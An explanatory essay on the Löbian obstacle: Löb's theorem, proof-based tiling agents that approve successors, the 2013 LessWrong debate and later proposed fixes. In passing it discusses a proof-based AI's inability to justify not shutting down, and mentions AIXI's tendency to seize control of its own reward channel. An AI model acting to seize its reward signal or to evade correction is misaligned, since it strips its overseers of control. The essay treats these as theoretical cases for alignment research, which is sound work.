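# Is the Löbian obstacle real, or an artifact of reasoning by proof?

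## What is the Löbian obstacle?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in mathematical logic for an artificial agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose such an agent can build a second agent, or rewrite its own program, and the new agent will reason from the same axioms. Before building it, the old agent must prove that the new one's actions will turn out well. The natural proof requires the claim that whatever those axioms prove is true, but a theorem that the logician Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955 implies that the old agent cannot prove this claim. In the obvious formalism, the agent can therefore approve a successor with weaker axioms but not one with the same axioms.

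Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem in a 2013 draft paper. Yudkowsky announced the draft on the discussion site LessWrong under the title *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent design "tiles" if it approves successors of the same design with no loss of strength at each step, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote down the most straightforward proof-based design they could and found that Löb's theorem prevents the agent from approving even a first successor of equal strength.

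### Theories, proofs and the soundness schema

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers and include the principle of induction. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can check such a list. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

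Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory T with enough arithmetic can describe its own proofs. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that "n is the code of a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers, like "n is divisible by seven" but more complex. T can therefore express "some number codes a proof of φ in T" as one of its own sentences. Logicians write this sentence as □φ and call □ a provability predicate. □φ is easy to confuse with T ⊢ φ, which is a statement about T, made from outside it, and means that T proves φ. □φ is a sentence inside T, which T may prove, refute or leave undecided.

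The soundness schema consists of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, meaning "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Anyone who relies on arithmetic without questioning it accepts all of them, since the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Weaver (2013) uses the schema to define what it means for a system to be sound in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*.

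If T proves φ, then it also proves □φ → φ, because any conditional follows from its right-hand side. By Löb's theorem, these are the only instances of the schema that T can prove about itself.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem reads: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin (Ahrenbach, 2024, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*). Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that H ↔ □H. By the definition of H, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

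The proof needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When T proves something, it can also prove that it does, by exhibiting the proof.
- Distribution (axiom K in modal logic): T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of a conditional and a proof of its left-hand side combine into a proof of its right-hand side, and T can verify this.
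- Axiom 4: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, now as something that T proves about itself.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Ahrenbach counts the existence of L as a fourth condition, since the theorem wouldn't apply to a language that can't express such a sentence.

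Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Each line below is something T proves.

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the definition of L
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution again
5. □L → □□L, by axiom 4
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the definition of L
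9. □L, by necessitation
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9

The derivation uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for any φ, even an absurd one, so T always proves that a proof of L would give a proof of φ. The only missing step is from "φ is provable" to "φ", and with that step T can finish the derivation regardless of φ's content.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, or that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

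In the LessWrong thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one commenter could not see why □φ → φ should make a system inconsistent when φ is a falsehood, since such formulas are common in type theory (a family of formal systems used in logic and programming). The formula can be true, and another theory can prove it about T without harm, but it causes problems when a theory proves it about itself.

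The derivation also never uses the fact that □ means "provable". Ahrenbach applies it to the modal logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. When self-referential sentences are added, S5 implies that the agent knows every sentence. KD45, the usual logic of belief, leads to a contradiction by a similar argument. So the theorem applies to any idealised reasoner that satisfies the conditions, whether or not its beliefs come from formal proofs. No human satisfies them, because necessitation requires the reasoner to believe every theorem of the logic, and distribution requires it to believe every consequence of its beliefs.

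### A parent, a child and a reservoir

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent follows one rule: it takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal. Take a program that operates the gates of a reservoir. Its goal, G, is that the water stays below the rim of the dam all year. Its theory T consists of Peano arithmetic plus axioms that describe the inflow, the gates and the computer exactly, so that every question about water levels is a matter of calculation. (Yudkowsky conceded that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He and Herreshoff used first-order logic because it has well-developed machinery for reasoning about reasoning.)

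An engineer offers the program a replacement with a much faster search routine. Call the existing program the parent and the replacement the child. The child has the same goal and reasons in the same T. It looks for a schedule of gate settings, and it runs a schedule b only after it has found a proof in T of the sentence

φ_b: "if the child runs schedule b, then G".

If it finds no such proof, it leaves the gates as they are, which T can prove to be safe.

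Switching on the child is itself an action, so the parent's rule applies to it. The parent needs T ⊢ (the child is switched on → G). It can read the child's source code, and T is strong enough to reason about programs, so the parent can establish this much:

(a) For every schedule b, if the child runs b, then □φ_b.

(b) If the child runs no schedule, then G.

To complete the argument it needs one thing more:

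(c) For every schedule b, if the child runs b, then G.

The goal follows from (b) and (c) together, whatever the child does. But the parent can't derive (c) from (a) without an extra assumption. Suppose the child runs b. By (a), T proves φ_b, the statement that if the child runs b, then G. To conclude G, the parent must get from □φ_b to φ_b, which requires the instance □φ_b → φ_b of the soundness schema. The parent needs such an instance for every schedule b.

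By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ_b → φ_b only for those schedules b for which it proves φ_b outright. So to trust the child about schedule b, the parent must already be able to prove what the child would have proved about it. With ten gate settings and a fresh choice every hour, there are 10^8760 schedules in a year. Some of those would flood the valley, and the parent has to show that the child will never choose them. It could do that by running the child's search to the end and seeing which schedule results, but it was trying to hand that work over to the child.

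The engineer also can't fix this by adding the missing sentences to T as axioms. If both programs reason in the enlarged theory, □ has to refer to that theory. The enlarged theory then proves its own soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including "if the child opens every gate at random, then G". The parent would therefore approve the child, and the child would approve anything.

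*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the general point in terms of trust. One proof system trusts another about φ if it proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself about φ only when it can already prove φ. The goal is for the parent to have general trust in the child, accepting whatever the child will conclude before the child concludes it. Löb's theorem limits the parent to case-by-case checking, where it accepts each conclusion only after verifying it.

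Weaver describes a smaller case in which the gap is easier to see. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant, M′, which reasons in the same system and reports that it has proved A. M can conclude from the report that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from that, so before acting it must check the proof line by line, even though it can tell in advance that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, if M finds a short argument that a proof of A exists but the proof itself is astronomically long.

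Having M check the proofs is fine for a theorem-proving assistant, which reports and waits, but less suitable for a successor that is supposed to take over. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adopted the principle that an agent should be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what the successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the parent had to derive the child's schedule to approve the child, the child could never be much better than the parent at finding schedules. The parent's proof therefore has to cover all of the child's actions at once, as (c) does.

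Weaver shows that quantifying in this way causes its own problem. Suppose M gives up the schema and requires only that whenever its system S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", S also proves "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove "for every n, S proves A(n)" by considering two cases. If n is not such a code, a finite check confirms it, so S proves A(n). If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). M's requirement would then have S prove "for every n, A(n)", which says that S is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove this if it is consistent.

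### Giving the child a weaker theory

An obvious patch is to have the parent reason in a stronger theory than the child. Let T+1 be the theory T with the soundness schema for T added, meaning every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". No contradiction follows, because the new axioms cover only proofs in T, not proofs in T+1. Suppose the parent reasons in T+1 and the child in T. The parent reads the child's code and learns that the child runs schedule b only if T proves φ_b. The extra axioms let the parent infer φ_b from the fact that T proves it. The rest of the derivation goes through, and the parent switches on the child.

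The child, however, has only T, so it can approve a grandchild that reasons in a weaker theory but not one that reasons in T. Designers can postpone this problem by giving the first agent a stronger theory. T+2 is T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and higher theories are defined the same way. An agent that starts with T+10 can have a line of ten successors, the last of which reasons in T. The designer of a system meant to improve itself many thousands of times would have to guess the number of improvements in advance.

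Starting with an infinite level does not help either. Let T+ω be the theory that contains T+n for every whole number n. It can prove each T+n sound, so the first agent can choose a child that uses any of them. But it has to choose a particular one, say T+1,000,000, and the number then falls with each generation as before. Logicians can define further levels past ω using the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. But every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such line of agents ends, however high it starts.

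With each step down, the agents also lose the ability to prove some theorems. Goodstein sequences give an example. A Goodstein sequence begins with any whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting one, the term after that from changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting one, and so on. The numbers can become enormous, yet every such sequence eventually reaches zero. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this for each particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement that it holds for all of them. PA plus its own soundness schema, in Weaver's version, which allows number variables, does prove the general statement. If the parent uses this stronger theory and the child uses plain PA, the parent can answer questions that the child cannot, which is a drawback if the agents are meant to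 improve themselves.

A footnote in the draft slightly oversimplified the underlying fact by saying that only stronger systems can prove weaker ones consistent. In the announcement thread, Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that two theories need not be comparable in strength. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent, for example, uses a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. Another commenter gave a simpler example, Robinson arithmetic (a very weak theory with no induction) plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

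Agents also cannot avoid the obstacle by alternating forever between two incomparable theories that prove each other consistent. Suppose T proves that U is consistent and U proves that T is consistent. Then T can prove that if T were inconsistent, U would be too, because U could prove T's inconsistency by checking the proof of a contradiction, and U also proves that T is consistent. Since T proves that U is consistent, T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem T must be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find formal constructions in which the chain can continue indefinitely, but these constructions have drawbacks.

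### The agent's own future

The child in the reservoir example could be the parent itself at a later time, running the same code in the same theory. So if the agent cannot prove something about an equal successor, it cannot prove it about its own later decisions either.

In the comment thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Wei Dai pointed out that, as a consequence, an AI that decides by proof alone cannot justify its refusal to shut down immediately. It will later have the option of doing something terrible, such as blowing up the Earth (Wei Dai's example), and it will take that option if it finds a proof that doing so maximises utility. To justify staying on, it would have to prove now that it will never find such a proof. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that T does *not* prove some given sentence also proves that T is consistent, and an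 agent that reasons in T cannot prove that.

Another commenter reduced this to a case that recurs in the later debate, in which someone offers the agent $10 to switch itself off for good. Suppose the agent ranks its options by the outcome it can prove each will at least achieve. It can prove that switching off yields $10. Staying on may well be worth much more, but its value depends on what the agent decides later, and the agent can't rule out the worst decision it might make. The most it can prove about staying on is that it will get at least the value of that worst outcome, so it takes the $10.

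The result depends somewhat on how the designer sets up the rule. If staying on is the default and needs no proof, the agent stays on, but it still cannot justify any plan whose value depends on its making good decisions later. The reservoir program could not justify installing a rain gauge in March to choose better gate settings in April, because the benefit would depend on decisions it cannot yet show to be good. A designer could add a rule that information is good. One participant in the thread thought this was less robust than building an agent that gathers information because it expects to make better decisions with it.

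The dispute is over whether the obstacle affects every agent that must rely on reasoning it has not yet done, or only agents that insist on proof. Wei Dai concluded that the fault lay in making decisions purely on proofs and had little to do with self-modification. Nick Beckstead doubted that anything like the obstacle would arise in practice, noting that evolution had produced people who seem to get past it. Jonah Sinick doubted that a model chosen so early would resemble the AI systems people eventually build. The commenter who had offered the $10 case replied that "an agent who uses proofs" is a type of agent and not a special situation, and that replacing proofs with probabilities softens the impossibility results without showing that self-trust is possible. Yudkowsky presented the obstacle as a precise example of standard methods going wrong when an agent reasons about itself, and as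 a place to start work. Others have since argued that it is narrower than it looks. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason probabilistically escape it, though they add that he gave no positive result to show such agents tiling. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* tentatively makes a similar claim about heuristic estimators, which are procedures that revise their estimates in response to arguments short of proof. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them, and it is plausible that one could trust itself.

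## What would it mean for the obstacle to be real?

People who argued in 2013 over whether the obstacle was real often had different claims in mind. At least four were in play:

- The theorem is correct, and it applies to agents that act only on proofs.
- The obstacle will cause trouble in practice. AI systems that people actually build will get stuck on it, or become unstable because of it.
- The obstacle is a precise symptom of a wider gap. Nobody has a formal account of an agent that trusts its own reasoning and is justified in doing so.
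- Working on the obstacle is a good use of effort, compared with other things the same people could do.

Nobody in the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* disputed the theorem, but a person can accept it without accepting the other claims. A person can also support the research while doubting the practical prediction. One participant, who had attended a workshop on the problem, did not expect the results to be relevant but was happy for MIRI to continue, because scientific fields that tolerate such programmes seem to be healthier.

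### What Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein claimed

When Sinick pressed Yudkowsky on why anyone should model self-modifying AI this way, Yudkowsky replied that the draft did not mean "We think this Godelian difficulty will block AI". He also did not think the formalism would suit an actual AI, or that a realistic agent would be a scaled-up version of it with some probabilities attached. He added that anyone able to build a Friendly AI (his term for an advanced AI with reliably good goals) would by then have solved the problem, perhaps as a side effect of solving something else. But he said it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the problem directly would bring anyone closer to building one.

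He did defend the claim about a wider gap, of which the Löbian obstacle was one part. The draft describes two more problems that it does not even partly solve. One concerns agents that use probabilities, and Yudkowsky thought it more important than the Löbian obstacle. A logical agent can have one component suggest a proof and another check it, since a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. But if a component suggests an argument that something is probable, a consideration it left out may overturn the argument. The other problem concerns agents with limited computing time, which cannot search for the best possible action. If they accept any action that is good enough, they may settle for far too little.

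Yudkowsky was therefore disclaiming only the idea that Löb's theorem in particular would cause disaster. He still expected problems with self-reference in general to be disastrous, because they would make an AI's goals unstable as it rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky argued that results about idealised agents matter even though real agents have limited computing power. He compared the problem to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. Building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, took much more than this description. But someone who could not give even this description would be confused about the rules of chess or about what playing it involves, and could not hope to write a practical program. Similarly, he argued, someone who cannot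 say how an idealised agent would approve an equal successor must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted that he could not be certain the two cases were analogous.

The comparison supports the claim that the theory has a gap. It gives less support to the idea that builders have to close the gap first, since people often make things work before they can explain them. Sinick's example was that someone can build a window shade, knowing it will block the light, without knowing how it does so. A shade is easy to test, though, and a bad one does no lasting harm. Even a participant who favoured the research thought "very far" was too strong, and preferred Paul Christiano's wording.

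Christiano had taken part in one of the MIRI workshops that refined the draft, and had raised the case of the agent that accepts $10 to switch itself off. He described his views as less extreme than Yudkowsky's. He agreed that the impossibility proof has limited relevance because real agents will probably fall outside the broad class it covers. But he thought the problem itself was real, because "we know of no agents that don't have the problem". In his view, any agent that reasons about its own reasoning has to solve it somehow, and no existing framework showed how. He allowed that studying such reasoning in general might be more productive than working on the Löbian case directly.

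This is a claim about what was known in 2013, and a single worked-out design would have refuted it. It also doesn't settle whether an agent would fail in practice. Programmers rely on a lot of software that nobody has proved correct, so the lack of a proof that some agent can trust itself is weak evidence that the agent will fail.

Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem with MIRI, came closest to making the practical prediction. Fallenstein thought that a safe AI would probably need a solution, because it would have to keep its goals through a very large number of rewrites. For an AI that only had to be capable, a solution might help. Wei Dai asked why people could not build a safe AI without a solution and let it find one while designing its successor. If humans have no built-in solution and can still build an AI that has one, the first AI should be able to do the same.

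Fallenstein gave two reasons against handing the problem to the AI. First, if the problem would take people years, handing it over saves time only if the AI is already much better than its designers at designing AI before its first rewrite. Second, until someone solves the problem, designers can't straightforwardly use mathematical logic when they build the AI's reasoning about its successors, which rules out a large share of possible designs. The second reason should persuade only people who already wanted to use logic there, and whether to use it was one of the points in dispute.

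### Beckstead's two questions

Nick Beckstead asked how the research would help in practice, and for a plausible, concrete example of a self-modification in which Löb's theorem would cause problems for an AI. He also asked whether people building advanced AI would run into the problem if MIRI did not work on it, and if so, why.

He suspected that the theorem mattered only when an agent tries to show that one set of basic standards for reasoning is better than another, and not when it gets faster computers or better search algorithms. His example was a person who forecasts the weather with a computer. If the two count as one system, that system modifies itself when the person upgrades the computer, and it meets no Löbian difficulty. He asked why a future AI should be any different.

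For an agent that acts on proofs, Beckstead's guess about the scope of the problem is wrong. The reservoir program, for example, cannot approve a replacement that differs only in its search routine. Christiano said the general issue is whether an agent can believe that its own operation will lead to good outcomes, as any sensible agent must. When Beckstead asked again for an example, Christiano offered the $10 case. That case is concrete enough, but it is known to be a problem only for an agent that decides by proof, and Beckstead had asked about more realistic systems.

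Yudkowsky answered by narrowing "self-modification" to mean an agent's deliberate editing of its own low-level algorithms. Another participant suggested why such editing might be special, comparing an upgrade to the weather computer to educating a person, and an AI rewriting its own code to something more like a person injecting a drug they have just invented. The drug might change their judgement or desires, they might not know its effects until they have taken it, and they might not want to reverse those effects afterwards. This is a good reason to check a modification before making it, but not a reason to expect trouble from Löb's theorem, since an agent that has never proved anything faces the same risk. Beckstead asked why Löbian problems in particular should arise only for direct editing, and the replies did not settle the question.

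He later broadened both questions, asking where machines might fail to reason properly about self-modification if nobody did this research, and why an AI's builders would neglect the research if the AI needed it to work at all. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, similarly thought that most of the issues MIRI was studying were prerequisites for any sort of AI, and he expected researchers to solve them as a by-product of more fundamental work. Wei Dai also saw that the research could be useful for any AI, and so he worried about publishing it. Since the obstacle affects planning as well as self-modification, a solution would help anyone trying to build a powerful AI, including people who took no care over safety.

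Christiano replied that people might build powerful AI without understanding how it behaves. People who had never heard of proof or probability, he said, might still arrive at deep belief nets (an early kind of deep neural network) by experiment, but someone who understood proof and probability would be better at predicting what a very powerful one would do. On this view, the research is useful even if AI systems work without it, because it helps people predict how those systems will behave. Beckstead said that this made more sense to him. He explained that he had only meant to claim that either AI would never need a solution or ordinary development would produce one.

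Christiano's reply is the best answer anyone gave to the second question, but it would justify research on almost any part of the theory of reasoning, not just the Löbian obstacle. The first question stayed open, and Beckstead still struggled to imagine what would go wrong in practice. A MIRI staff member agreed that the organisation had a lot left to explain about why a solution would help and why AI builders would not find one anyway.

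### Sinick's argument from many models

Jonah Sinick, who has a doctorate in pure mathematics, objected to the choice of model. He argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, which keeps changing itself and in a sense aims at a higher GDP, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions according to which scores lead to wins. Each model would raise quite different safety problems. If there are something like 10^10 models, all about equally likely to describe the first advanced AI, work on any one of them will almost certainly be irrelevant. Sinick thought it was better to wait until the likely form of AI was clearer, and meanwhile to spread good reasoning and help capable, well-meaning people reach positions of influence.

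Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another. Every new program is unique, but programmers don't start each one from nothing. By Sinick's reasoning, sixty years of AI research could not have produced a useful idea, since each piece concerned one design among billions. Yudkowsky said he would have welcomed a paper about an economy that builds a second economy while keeping its prices tied to a fixed set of basic values, because it would be a new angle on how a system can preserve its goals. Even a flawed model can help. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, had made it easier for critics to state its flaws, such as its tendency to seize control of its own reward channel.

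This makes the figure of 10^10 irrelevant, since that figure matters only if we can learn nothing about the other models from results about one. But it does not show that this particular result applies to the other models, and Yudkowsky himself had pointed out that the draft's methods rely on a feature of logic that probabilistic reasoning lacks. The same question may arise for other designs even if the draft's partial solutions do not help answer it there.

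Sinick also argued that theorists working decades ahead of the technology cannot use experiments to narrow down the possible designs. The engineers who designed the first bridges had trillions of combinations of materials and features to choose from, but once they learned that a material was too weak, they could discard every design that used it.

Sinick and Yudkowsky traced much of their disagreement to their views on the state of AI. Sinick believed that no known research programme had a reasonable chance of leading to general AI, and said he would have to reconsider his position entirely if he learned otherwise. A participant reported, with permission, that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson held a related view. Aaronson thought AI was probably centuries away, which made it hard to know what would help, but a significant chance of AI within a few decades would almost certainly change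 his mind about which tasks were most pressing. The progress of neural networks since then has badly weakened this reason for waiting. But neural networks do not choose their actions by proof, so Sinick's doubts about the proof-based model have held up better than his doubts about progress towards general AI.

### Dewey's assessment and later views

MIRI later placed the problem within a larger programme it called highly reliable agent design. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as the search for an agent architecture that will reliably pursue some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The agenda emphasises this programme partly because, of the challenges it describes, this one raised the most questions that researchers could already work on.

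In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of the programme. He estimated that a mature version of the research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if they did little other safety research, and about a 10 per cent chance given the other research they were likely to do. These estimates cover work on decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty as well as an agent's trust in its successors, so they do not apply to the Löbian obstacle alone.

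Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, which was close in spirit to MIRI's work, had not been applicable either. He also gave weight to the programme's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked outside computer scientists to review five of the papers. Some reviewers found individual results novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded from the reviews that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano's writing.

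Much of Dewey's remaining confidence rested on the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still neural networks that learn from data, so by his own reasoning the estimate should now be lower. Despite his doubts, he favoured funding some of the work because few others would pay for it, he respected the judgement of MIRI's researchers, and he thought a 10 per cent chance of its being very helpful was enough to justify supporting a small group.

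The assessment also bears on Beckstead's request for a concrete example. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed cases for the research. The most convincing one they found did not depend on any specific failure, but on the general claim that people who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, some of which could be catastrophic. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, broadly accepted this summary. He said that MIRI chose basic problems because it expected solutions to help with many kinds of failure at once, and seldom because a problem matched one particular failure. He drew a comparison with the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character, when storing the string's length would have been safer. The choice seemed small, but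 it was still causing security flaws decades later. This is a reasonable case for basic research, but it does not provide the kind of example Beckstead wanted.

A participant in the discussion at *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted another defence, from a 2017 blog post on treating AI safety research as a portfolio. According to the post, MIRI's work helped cover the range of possibilities because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This argument starts from much the same uncertainty as Sinick's but reaches the opposite conclusion, that if nobody knows which model will turn out to be right, some researchers should work on the neglected ones. It supports giving MIRI's work a modest share of the total effort, which is roughly what Dewey recommended.

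The disagreement continued after that exchange. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still counted the programme among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

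## Can an agent keep using proofs and still trust an equal successor?

The reservoir program's failure to approve its replacement depends on three choices that a designer could make differently. Its theory T has enough arithmetic to form sentences that refer to themselves, its provability predicate □ meets the three derivability conditions, and its rule for action requires a proof of the goal G, that the water stays below the rim, rather than something weaker, such as a proof that G is provable. Logicians and AI researchers have tried changing each of these. Changing the theory or its logic has serious drawbacks and adds little trust, while changing the rule for action works better.

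### Changing the theory or its logic

The logician Dan Willard built consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to these theories because they are too weak. They treat subtraction and division as the basic operations and cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, a fact that Gödel's argument relies on.

For the reservoir program, a proof of consistency would be as useful as a proof of soundness. Suppose T proved φ_b, the sentence "if the child runs schedule b, then G", and φ_b was false. Then the child runs b and the water passes the rim. T could establish both facts by calculation, so it would also refute φ_b. Therefore, if T is consistent, any φ_b it proves is true. This argument works only because a finite calculation can refute a false φ_b. If the goal were that someone eventually repairs every leak in the dam, no finite calculation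 could show that a leak stays open for ever, and a consistent theory could prove the goal even though it was false.

However, an agent that cannot assume that products always exist loses much of the general mathematics that engineers use to analyse dams and programs. It is also unclear whether so weak a theory could apply the argument in the last paragraph to itself.

Ahrenbach gives up axiom 4 and keeps self-referential sentences, arguing that people can understand them and that advanced artificial agents will too. Applied to beliefs, axiom 4 means that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Line 5 of Löb's derivation depends on this. Ahrenbach's two logics keep distribution, necessitation, and the principles that knowledge is true and that an agent's beliefs do not contradict each other. In place of axiom 4, the stronger logic requires that an agent never believe φ while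 believing that it does not know φ. The weaker one requires only that an agent never believe φ while knowing that it does not know φ.

A proof-based agent's designer cannot choose to drop axiom 4. Checking a proof is mechanical, and T is strong enough to describe the check, so T proves □φ → □□φ. Ahrenbach's logics therefore describe a different kind of reasoner, which can believe something without believing that it believes it.

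Even for that reasoner, removing axiom 4 does not solve the problem. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, and so the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N. But that is what N says, so we have proved N, and by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This argument, called the knower paradox, uses only necessitation and the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and Ahrenbach keeps both. He shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms, but his proof uses models in which no sentence can behave like N.

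Belief avoids the paradox because nothing in these logics implies that beliefs are true. But a parent has to believe that the beliefs of a child that reasons as it does are true. Suppose we add this as a principle, so that for every φ the agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ". Let M be the sentence "I do not believe M". The agent then believes "if I believe M, then I do not believe M". It must therefore believe that it does not believe M, and so it believes M. We derived this from the logic alone, so by necessitation the agent also believes that it believes M. These two beliefs about whether it believes M contradict each other, which the logic forbids. An agent without axiom 4 avoids Löb's theorem, but it still cannot trust reasoners like itself in general.

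### Proving consistency one case at a time

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, keeps Peano arithmetic (PA) and its logic unchanged. He argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we take consistency to be an infinite series of statements instead of a single one.

Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence "for every n, C(n)". Artemov argues that David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central aim of logic, in effect worked with the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. PA proves each of these, but the single sentence does not follow from them in PA. This is because PA's axioms also allow non-standard interpretations with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and C may fail for one of the extras.

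Artemov takes a proof of a series to consist of a procedure that turns each n into a PA-proof of C(n) and a PA-proof that the procedure always works. He calls this a selector proof and points out that mathematicians use such proofs without comment. For example, to show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a procedure for multiplying out any particular pair.

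One of Artemov's examples resembles the theory T+ω. It starts with PA, adds the axiom that PA is consistent, then adds the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on through all the whole numbers. Let U be the theory with all of these axioms. Each proof in U uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage n, and U has an axiom stating that stage n is consistent. U can therefore prove that the proof does not end in a contradiction. PA can do something similar for itself, because each PA-proof uses finitely many of PA's axioms, and PA can prove that any given finite set of its own axioms is consistent.

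Selector proofs are stronger evidence than a guarantee that each instance has a proof. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that some series have a proof of every instance but no selector proof.

Critics accept the mathematics but dispute what it means. According to *serial discussion*, PA has proved only that for each n there is a proof that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that n does not code one, we have to assume that what PA proves is true, which takes us outside PA. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, calls the notion "very weak" and compares it to a device of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who counted a derivation as a proof only if no earlier derivation established the opposite. Many theories can prove their own consistency in Rosser's sense.

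The critics' point is the important one for an agent deciding whether to act. Weaver's argument by cases, which handles codes of contradictions by noting that an inconsistent theory proves everything, already gives a procedure of Artemov's kind. PA can verify that this procedure always works, but an inconsistent theory could verify the same about itself. Artemov's own procedure is more informative because it uses the axioms in each proof to show why that proof is harmless. But a parent that knew only that some such procedure existed would have no evidence that its theory was safe to act on.

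### Proving that the child stays within the parent's standard

Case-by-case provability does suggest a more modest aim for the parent. It can try to show that whatever the child proves, the parent could prove too. In symbols, it wants T to prove, for every φ,

(the child proves φ) → □φ.

This is easy to prove because it is a fact about strings of symbols. The parent can see in the child's code that the child accepts a proof only if every line is an axiom of T or follows by one of T's rules. The child may also use extra axioms, as long as the parent can derive them. Inserting those derivations turns any of the child's proofs into a proof in T, and T can show by induction on the length of the proof that the conversion always works. Soundness, which Löb's theorem stops T from proving, is harder because it relates the symbols to the water.

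The easier result alone doesn't permit the parent to switch on the child. The parent's rule requires a proof that switching on the child leads to G, and the parent has shown only that every schedule the child runs will come with a proof in T. The difference matters if, for example, a designer mistyped an axiom and made T inconsistent. T would then prove that opening every gate at once is safe, and the child might open them, even though it had still proved nothing the parent couldn't prove.

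But the parent was already running this risk. Whenever it moved a gate because of a proof in T, it relied on T being sound, which it had never proved either. So a designer has some reason to change the rule for action so that the parent can rely on the child's proofs in the same way.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

The simplest change is to let the agent act on □φ wherever it could act on φ. Weaver's machine M could then act as soon as its assistant reported a proof, without checking it line by line. Weaver shows that this doesn't help when M has proved only that each A(n) is provable, because "for every n, A(n)" may have no proof. It also doesn't help when M has proved only "either A is true or A is provable". M could act if it had proved either half, but it can't tell which half holds.

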